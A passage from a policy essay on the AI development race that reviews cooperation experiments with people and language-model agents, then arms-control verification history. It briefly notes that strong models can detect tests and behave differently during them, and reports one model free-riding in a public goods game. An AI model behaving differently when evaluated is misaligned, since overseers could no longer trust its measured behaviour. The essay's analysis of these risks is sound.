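If Rendall and colleagues are right about the danger, a well-informed government may hold back once it is assured that its rivals will too, or on the evidence alone. They also suggest sharing solutions to the alignment problem with rivals, since no country gains when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

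Sharing knowledge would not be enough if some developers ignored it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If careless developers can build dangerous systems first, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Cautious developers would then need a way to restrain the careless ones, even if they needed no enforcement among themselves.

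### Acting before the estimates agree

Estimating *q* is mostly a technical problem. Researchers can test how often models break rules, whether control methods work, and whether models trained in similar ways fail in the same way. This is difficult, partly because the best models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. *p* is even harder to estimate because it also depends on how much less careful developers become under pressure. Researchers can study this by, for example, checking whether companies shorten their safety tests after a rival releases a model.

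People cannot decide what to do from measurements alone while the estimates are disputed. Suppose one government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the top row of the payoff table is right and a 40 percent chance that the bottom row is. Its average estimates are *q* = 0.18 and *p* = 0.32, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so it wants to race. A second government reverses the weights and gets *q* = 0.22 and *p* = 0.38, so it prefers to hold back whatever its rival does. Both governments could have read the same research, and someone would still have to decide which side must prove its case.

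Some evidence should still change minds. People who see AI as a normal technology should worry more if models repeatedly escape well-designed controls, if AI greatly speeds up AI research, or if hospitals and armies quickly hand important decisions to AI. People who fear a race should worry less if controls keep working on much stronger models, if accidents stay local and lead to lasting fixes, and if companies with better safety records win customers. The case for racing would also be weaker if a lead in AI turned out to last only months, as long as that was too short a time to do decisive harm.

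Rivals could agree in advance on what to do if some of this evidence appeared, without first agreeing on *p* and *q*. A developer that is sure its models will pass a test gives up little by promising to stop if they fail, provided its rivals make the same promise and it can check that they keep it.

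## Experiments on whether abler players or better rules produce cooperation

To test the claim that institutions, not intelligence, solve coordination problems, researchers can have groups of different ability play the same game, or have people of similar ability play under different rules.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

The most direct test of ability is *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019). The researchers gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test and brought them back two days later to play games in separate high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The students didn't know how the researchers had sorted them, and when about 100 were later asked to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence. In total, 792 people took part in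 the paper's games and earned about £20 each.

In the main game, pairs of anonymous players chose, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. When a match ended, players moved to a new partner, and they kept playing matches for 45 minutes. The table shows what a player earned in one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
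|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring group but stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring one.

A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, but risks losing 23 points in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. Low-scoring players were more likely to take the 2 points just after a round in which both had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", where people can state a rule but fail to apply it. High-scoring players were also at least as likely as low-scoring players to answer a defection with one of their own, which taught their partners that defecting wasn't worthwhile. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was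 right or felt nice, so motive probably doesn't explain the difference in their behavior.

Low-scoring players also did better in sessions that included high-scoring players. Cooperation was about 14 percent lower in the low-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, which reduced payoffs by about 3.5 points a round. The high-scoring and mixed sessions did not differ significantly.

### Where ability made no difference

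The researchers then cut the chance of another round to 50 percent and kept the same payoffs. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual high-scoring session, where it rose.

A calculation helps to explain why. Suppose a player chooses between defecting in every round and cooperating until the partner defects, then defecting for the rest of the match. These are the player's expected earnings over a whole match:

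| Chance of another round | Both start by cooperating | Player cooperates, partner always defects | Player always defects, partner cooperates | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 192 | 87 | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | 96 | 37 | 75 | 50 |

In both rows, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperative partner. Cooperating still requires trust, since even an intelligent player can't know what an anonymous stranger will do, and it requires more trust in the 50 percent row. A player should cooperate if the partner is more than 16 percent likely to do the same in the 75 percent row, and more than 38 percent likely in the 50 percent row.

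Ability also made little difference in a game that was a stag hunt from the start. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. In a version of the Bach and Stravinsky game, where players did best by taking turns, the high-scoring group started alternating slightly sooner, but after that both groups alternated equally reliably. The gap between the groups returned in a fourth game, in which players could earn 48 each by compromising or gain 4 more by breaking the compromise. Ability therefore helped when players faced a small temptation in every round and had a lot to lose later by giving in.

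Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that disclosing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. In one version of the turn-taking game, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. The Warwick researchers had seen no such effect in two early sessions where they told students their own score and the session's average.

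### Talking and punishing

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with games about a shared resource, such as a fishery, that people can ruin by taking too much. In some games the players could talk, once or repeatedly, but not punish each other. In others they could punish each other but not talk, and in a third kind they talked once and could then punish each other repeatedly.

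In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Ostrom reports that laboratory subjects took too much from a shared resource when they made anonymous decisions and couldn't communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. In theory, promises shouldn't help players in a prisoner's dilemma who care only about their earnings. One explanation for the result is that people dislike breaking their word to someone they have met, so their real payoffs differ from the money on offer.

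*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* later found that penalties raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not players could also talk. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. Penalties had helped in related games, but there every unit a player contributed was worth the same. In many fisheries, a tenth boat does more harm than a second. Players sharing such a resource therefore have to work out how much to use as well as resist using more, and they can agree on an amount more easily by talking than by fining each other.

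These results fit Keohane's view of institutions as places to negotiate better than the view that equates institutions with enforcement. They also offer some hope that AI mediators could help rivals reach agreements. But a student making a promise across a table has only a little money at stake, while a chief executive making the same promise answers to investors and may leave the company before having to keep it.

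### People who chose to be punishable

In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose whether to be subject to penalties. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and described the original in detail in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023).

In the original experiment, 84 participants played a public goods game in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In every round, each person joined one of two communities, received 20 tokens, and chose how many to contribute to its fund. The experimenters multiplied each community's fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one of the communities, members could use each of these tokens either to add one token to another member's earnings or to remove three.

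If all 12 people joined one community and contributed everything, they would each end the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributed, they would each have 40. But a member who kept all 20 of their tokens would gain 17.33, because their share of the fund would shrink by only 2.67. Six penalty tokens from the other members would remove 18, leaving that member worse off than if they had contributed. However, members have to pay for the penalty tokens they assign, so each would prefer that the others did it.

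Only 37 percent of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round, but 93 percent chose it in the last. In that last round, its members contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, against 3.2 in the other community, and earned more, 51.4 against 41.9. Before the fifth round, they had earned less than members of the other community, who could free ride without being punished, so a group that judged sanctions by their early results would have dropped them.

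Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, and the result met all their criteria in five. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants ended up in the community with sanctions, and they earned 42.6 tokens, compared with 41.3 for those outside it. In Warsaw, sanctions raised contributions to 18 tokens, but the gain in earnings was too uncertain to count as a success. The effect varied even among the five successes, with people who chose sanctions contributing an average of only 10.7 tokens in the last round in Valencia, compared with 19.8 in Zurich.

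This is some of the best evidence that people will accept an institution that can hurt them. It only partly addresses the problem of who builds the institution, because the experimenters had already built it and participants only had to join. Each community also shared its fund among its own members, so people who stayed out got nothing from the contributions inside. In AI development, by contrast, if three developers reduce the risk of a catastrophe by slowing down, a fourth that refuses to join is safer too.

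### When people punished the cooperators

Other players might also misuse the power to punish. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on identical public goods games played by 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with penalties and ten without. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A penalty cost the punisher one token and the target three, and the target never learned who had imposed it.

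The table gives the average contribution, out of 20, in eight of the cities.

| City | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Penalties raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of those 11, and made no significant difference in the other five. In similar earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, penalties had always raised contributions.

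Students in every city punished free riders to a fairly similar degree. The cities differed much more in "antisocial punishment", where students punished someone who had contributed as much as they had or more. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, and the correlation was very strong (−0.90).

Such punishment undermines the rule by removing the reward for contributing. In a group of four, a student gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If free riders can expect to lose 15 tokens in penalties and contributors none, students do better by contributing. But if contributors can expect to lose 6, contributing saves only 9 in penalties, so students do better by free riding even though free riders are still punished more.

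Revenge was probably part of the reason. Students who had been punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, perhaps because cooperators were the people most likely to have punished them. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. The same rule can therefore work well in one place and fail in another, although correlations across 16 groups of students can't show that weak norms caused the punishment. Lo Iacono and colleagues had hoped to run their own experiment outside Europe, but the pandemic forced them to drop New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, and they warn against assuming that their results hold in other cultures.

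Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the harm done by antisocial punishment is another reason modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. States have no higher authority to which they can leave punishment. A government sanctioned for breaking an AI agreement could retaliate against the governments that kept it, and they might then hesitate to impose sanctions again.

### Language models in the same game

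*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) presented GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that they can use up. Smaller models often exhausted it, which suggested that more capable models might cooperate better.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, got a different result when they adapted the 2006 two-community game for AI agents. They ran it with seven agents for 15 rounds, between January and March 2025. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the experimenters shuffled their identities every round.

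| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
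| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The ordinary models fill the top four rows. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, free-rode, as Olson would have predicted of a clever farmer. One of its written explanations stated that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Its agents earned less than Llama's, which contributed almost everything.

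The title overstates the results. When the experimenters raised o3-mini's reasoning setting, it contributed more but earned less. At the highest setting, it earned less than the 40 tokens that agents would get if nobody contributed or punished. The experimenters could afford only one run at that setting and one with o1-preview, compared with five for each of the others.

The instructions also didn't give the agents a goal. A model that interprets "play this game" as "earn as much as you can" will behave differently from one that interprets it as "help the group", even if both reason equally well. So the experiment may have measured the models' default goals as much as their ability to pursue them.

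Another possible reason ability seemed to help the Warwick students but not these models is that the students kept the same partner for a whole match. They could reward or punish that partner in the next round, and a good strategy depends on doing this well. An agent that can't recognise anyone from one round to the next can't play tit for tat, although it can still use sanctions within a round.

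The experiment provides less evidence about rules, because every model faced the same choice of communities. The agents that cooperated also rarely used penalties. People in the original human experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt that the models understood deterrence.

Developers have since released far more capable models and trained them differently, so today's models may not free ride like o1-mini or give like Llama. But the experiments still show that skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation, so anyone who plans to let AI agents negotiate or manage a shared resource should test the model they intend to use under the rules it will face.

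### What the games imply for companies and states

The strict claim that institutions matter and intelligence doesn't is false as a general rule. The Warwick students all had the same payoffs and the same chance of another round, yet the abler groups cooperated about twice as much. The experimenters had set up the repetition that made this possible, as a defender of the claim could point out. But repetition can also arise without anyone planning it, as when AI companies compete for the same customers and staff year after year.

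The Warwick result may still not carry over to AI companies. Low-scoring students lost out mostly by taking a small gain and forgetting the losses that would follow. A company with a strategy department and months to decide is less likely to make that kind of mistake. If it races, it probably has a reason, so making it more intelligent may do little to make it cooperate.

Penalties would also be harder to apply outside the laboratory. A computer showed each player exactly what the others had contributed and removed tokens from anyone they punished, so nobody could hide a contribution or refuse to pay. Real inspectors can miss a data centre, and a powerful state can ignore a fine. Lo Iacono and colleagues add that they don't know how expensive punishing can become before people stop doing it, or whether larger groups would find it easier or harder. They compared penalties only with no penalties,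 and suggest testing them against central enforcement, reputation systems, communication and excluding offenders.

Like the AI race, the games had few players, between two and twelve. The largest difference is that no player could win outright. A student who trusted the wrong partner lost a few points and soon met a new partner. If a lead in AI could be decisive, the nearest comparison is the Warwick game with only a 50 percent chance of another round, in which the abler students also mostly failed to cooperate.

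## What arms control shows about checking a rival

Unlike the players in the laboratory games, governments have to find out for themselves whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and inspections can put the rival in danger. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how someone might attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this danger is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

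Coe and Vaynman begin with the same puzzle Fearon raised about war, which is why rivals fail to make a deal that would leave both better off. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that money by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would otherwise produce. People usually explain the failure by saying that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it is complying can let inspectors go wherever they like, and they ask why states so often refuse to do so.

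### Enough openness, but not too much

In one model of arms control, state A checks whether state B is building a weapon it has promised not to build. A deal can work only if B is open enough to expect that A would catch it cheating, but not so open that A would gain more by attacking with what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

An invented example shows how these can conflict. Suppose the deal is worth 20 to B, or 0 if A catches B cheating. Building the weapon in secret costs 2 and has a 20 percent chance of success within a year, and success is worth 50. If the project isn't finished by then, A discovers it with probability *t*, and otherwise B keeps its 20. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (1 − *t*) × 20 − 2 = 24 − 16*t*. B does at least as well by keeping the deal if *t* is 25 percent or more.

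Now suppose the deal is worth 60 to A. Attacking would be worth 50 if B stayed closed, but inspections help A choose its targets, so the value of attacking rises to 50 + 20*t*. A keeps the deal only if *t* is 50 percent or less. Any level of openness between 25 and 50 percent therefore works for both sides.

If B's chance of finishing the weapon within a year were 40 percent instead of 20, A would need to catch at least 83 percent of violations to deter B. A would attack long before B became open enough for that, so no deal would be possible, even though both states would still prefer a deal to an arms race.

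Sometimes A's own spies and satellites are enough to check that B is complying. B then doesn't have to allow inspections, which avoids the danger they create. Coe and Vaynman expect deals of this kind for weapons that are large, slow to build and easy to recognise.

The model also implies that if openness gave A no military advantage, the two states could always reach a deal, even over a decisive weapon. With perfect inspection, A would know at once if B started building and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by trying one.

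The model assumes that A responds as soon as it knows its rival is cheating. If Dodge is right that elected leaders are slow to admit such cheating, even perfect inspection may not protect their countries. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a few would make little difference, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it had complied.

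### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had ended its programmes to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programmes had continued. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders learned about most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American intelligence agencies therefore didn't find the lack of evidence for continuing programmes reassuring.

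Inspectors could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons by searching everywhere, but the United States was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. He lived in his palaces, which were also big enough to hide weapons work. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Most of the inspections Iraq obstructed were at sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

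Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted inspections, but less certain that this would have prevented the war, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

The great powers faced the same problem between the world wars. In 1922 they agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one "from one source or another". Armies and air forces were harder to count, because conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. But Allied inspectors had shown in defeated Germany that it was possible to check them.

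Britain nevertheless refused to let inspectors in. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. If France found out, it would have reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly it had defended the Philippines. The powers never agreed to limit their air or land forces.

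Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War negotiations that failed with later ones on similar weapons that succeeded. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces but reached no agreement. In 1972 they agreed to limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. But the United States was far ahead in missiles in 1964, and a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, so it had less reason to refuse.

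The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a closer comparison, because the weapons were the same in both rounds. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would let Soviet inspectors into factories that held stealth and radar secrets. In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

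Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were resisting inspection to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would be embarrassing but wouldn't help the Americans win a war. Coe and Vaynman count this as evidence for the trade-off, since the Soviet government now thought inspections were less dangerous. It is also evidence that politics mattered, because it took new leaders to question the generals.

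By their calculation, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They show that the trade-off blocked some negotiations in each setting, but some of that spending would have continued for other reasons even without the trade-off.

They suggest that states could avoid the trade-off by using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. This is similar to Forethought's confidential AI auditor. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a state might not.

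### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to work out which make the trade-off worst. They assessed how easily an observer can tell the military version of each technology from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also assessed how widely armed forces and businesses use each technology, because inspectors learn more unrelated secrets when its use is widespread.

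| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible if inspectors have limited access |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

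The pattern fits the trade-off well, but that may be partly because Vaynman and Volpe already knew which technologies states had managed to limit when they rated those technologies. Their argument is also about obstacles, and they don't claim that technology decides the outcome. Even when missiles are easy to count, two states can fail to limit them because one thinks it is winning.

### Nine attempts compared

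The table covers nine attempts to limit weapons. In the column on checking, "satellites" also includes other intelligence a state can gather without its rival's help.

| Attempt | Terms | How the parties checked | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Caps on battleships, with Japan allowed three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States | Spies and press reports | Lapsed at the end of 1936 | Japan wanted equality and gave notice that it was leaving |
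| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would then give up its bombs | Inspectors with wide access, and no veto over punishment | Never adopted | The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and wouldn't give up its veto |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five recognised nuclear powers; other members do without nuclear weapons | Safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Still in force, but North Korea left in 2003 and later tested a bomb | Most members preferred to stay non-nuclear if their neighbours did |
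| SALT I, 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Later agreements replaced it | Both sides could count silos, but they put more warheads on each missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 | It wanted defences against smaller nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A complete ban | No inspections; members can complain to the UN Security Council | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale | Work on weapons was easy to hide, and most members had little use for them |
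| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | A ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the United States left in 2019 | The United States accused Russia of cheating, and China was never a member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A complete ban, with destruction of existing stocks | A standing international inspectorate | Still in force; members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 | Most armies saw little value in the weapons, but Syria used them after joining |
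| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers each | Inspectors, exchanges of data and satellites | Expired on 5 February 2026 | Relations broke down, and the United States wanted a treaty that also covered China |

The Baruch Plan had the strongest inspection and enforcement of the nine, and it was the only one that never took effect. Its order of steps would have made the Soviet Union, the weaker side, take the larger risk first. The Soviets were working on their own bomb and would have had to open their territory while the United States still had the only nuclear weapons. If the Americans had later changed their minds, they would have kept their bombs and known much more about Soviet industry.

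The Washington treaty had the opposite problem. Everyone could see the ships, but Japan didn't need to cheat because it could leave. Inspection can reveal that a rival is departing from the limits, but other states still need an effective response. The INF Treaty ended in a similar way, since the United States detected what it considered a violation but found no response that brought Russia back into compliance.

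The bans on biological and chemical weapons come closest to a test of inspection. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention, which had no inspections, and then expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Inspectors might have uncovered the programme, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that they would have had difficulty because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a company may have valuable secrets in the same building. Later negotiations to add inspections failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls.

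Inspectors have had more success with chemical weapons, but mostly with stocks that governments admitted having. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same weakness. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared nuclear sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The agency has since gained stronger powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them.

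### How much checking is enough

Even with better instruments, a government still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the ban on all nuclear tests that Wiesner and York hoped for. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some inspections. As Daley describes it, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientist's calculation. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

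Compromising on five inspections might not have saved the comprehensive ban, because there were other disagreements too. But the episode shows how opponents of an agreement can use a real technical doubt. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavern. Opponents treated this as proof that nobody could police the ban, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavern in secret. Both sides' technical points were accurate, but they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

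How closely rivals need to monitor each other should depend on what a violation could achieve. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement to have no nuclear weapons needs much closer monitoring than one that allows each side a hundred. Ten hidden bombs would transform the balance in the first case but matter much less in the second.

New START was closer to the second case. In its last years, American intelligence could rule out a major Russian violation without inspectors, but not a minor one. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists 18 inspections a year and two exchanges of data among the treaty's terms. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of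 American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials later saw no large Russian build-up, but thought that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

Satellites can count missiles but can't see how many warheads are inside each one. Inspectors could probably have checked whether either side had a few extra warheads. A few extra hardly matter when each side has about 1,550, but they could still give opponents of a treaty an argument for leaving it.

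The treaty ended for other reasons. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea but the United States never formally answered. American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. One of them, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). China refused to join nuclear disarmament talks because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the other two countries.

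Each of these positions makes some sense. The United States doesn't want limits that leave one rival free to grow, and China doesn't want limits that keep it behind. Japan had the same complaint as China in the 1930s. Better verification wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

### What the longer record suggests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked at a much wider range of attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Of the 44 entries in their summary, they rate 29 as at least partly successful, 6 as failures and 3 as short-lived. Another 3 collapsed as power spread beyond the two Cold War superpowers, and nobody knows how well the 3 oldest worked.

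A success rate of about two-thirds doesn't mean that a new attempt would have the same chance. Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete in weapons without any limits, and their list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to control. The list includes three unwritten understandings, such as the superpowers' restraint over anti-satellite weapons, and counts all three as successes. An unwritten understanding that failed would look like ordinary competition, so it probably wouldn't be on the list. Scharre and Lamberth also rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful with some exceptions, which is generous because one of the countries that violated it was a superpower.

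They explain the record with two broad factors. States have to want the limit, which depends mostly on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising they think it is. The limit also has to be workable, which is more likely when the rule is clear, armies can follow it, each side can see whether the other is complying, and few countries need to agree.

Nuclear and chemical weapons show that states' willingness to give up a weapon depends on how useful it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but their owners won't give them up because no other weapon can replace them. Chemical weapons are less useful, though even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing. Most states decided that this advantage wasn't worth the suffering, or the risk that the enemy would use gas too.

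Simple rules also have a better record. Three of the 44 entries regulate how militaries may use a weapon, without banning it or limiting its numbers. The rules on submarines and the 1980 rules on land mines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Submarine crews were supposed to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to follow this rule early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Very precise wording can also leave loopholes. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking it.

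Accidents can also destroy an agreement. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German crews lost their way and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then began the Blitz. One mistake started the retaliation, as it can between two players of tit for tat.

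Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference. The fear that the other side would respond in kind mattered more. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that one side rarely showed restraint alone.

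### Inspection, deterrence or better relations

These explanations are hard to separate. People judge a weapon's usefulness partly in hindsight. If states had never managed to ban chemical weapons, historians might now explain the failure by citing the value of forcing an enemy into gas masks. Low military value also can't explain every success, because the missiles that the INF Treaty banned were among the most modern in either arsenal.

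Deterrence explains more of the wartime cases. Nazi Germany murdered people with poison gas but didn't use it against armies that could reply with gas, and neither side had inspectors to prevent it. Syria's government used gas against people who had no such weapons. But deterrence works only when the victim can tell what has happened and can still respond. A secret stock of anthrax may go unnoticed, unlike gas on a battlefield.

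Inspection therefore seems to matter most when a state could gain by cheating in secret and would stop if others found out. It adds less when satellites can detect the weapons anyway, or when a state is willing to leave the treaty openly. This would explain why the naval powers didn't need inspectors in 1922, and why the lack of them did so much harm to the ban on biological weapons.

Friendlier politics clearly helped in 1987, but Vaynman (2026) argues that rivals don't need friendly relations before they can reach an agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she finds that domestic upheaval can open the way to one by making other governments less sure of their beliefs about the country. The upheaval might be mass protest, a new cabinet or a change of leader, though the new leader may turn out no better than the old one.

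Suppose an agreement with intrusive inspections is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies and −2 if the rival cheats, while having no agreement is worth 0. A state that sees a 90 percent chance of cheating expects to lose 1.4 by signing. If a change of government lowers that chance to 50 percent, the state expects to gain 1. It still doesn't trust its rival, and it might not sign without inspectors to limit the damage from cheating.

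Upheaval has a different effect on states that already get along. Vaynman expects them to start with informal restraint, since they see no need for monitoring. When upheaval makes them less sure of each other, they write the understanding down and add light checks, such as reports on what each side is doing. Upheaval leads to more agreements in both cases, but those between former enemies need much closer inspection.

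This is more hopeful than Gray's paradox, and it suggests that governments should prepare verification plans while agreement still looks impossible, so they can act when an opening comes. But upheaval can also end agreements. Coe and Vaynman note that political changes in Japan and Germany led both countries to abandon the naval limits. A new American president took office in 2025, but that didn't produce a successor to New START. One missed opportunity doesn't refute a claim about averages, but it shows that uncertainty alone is not enough to produce an agreement.

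### Whether the treaties changed anything

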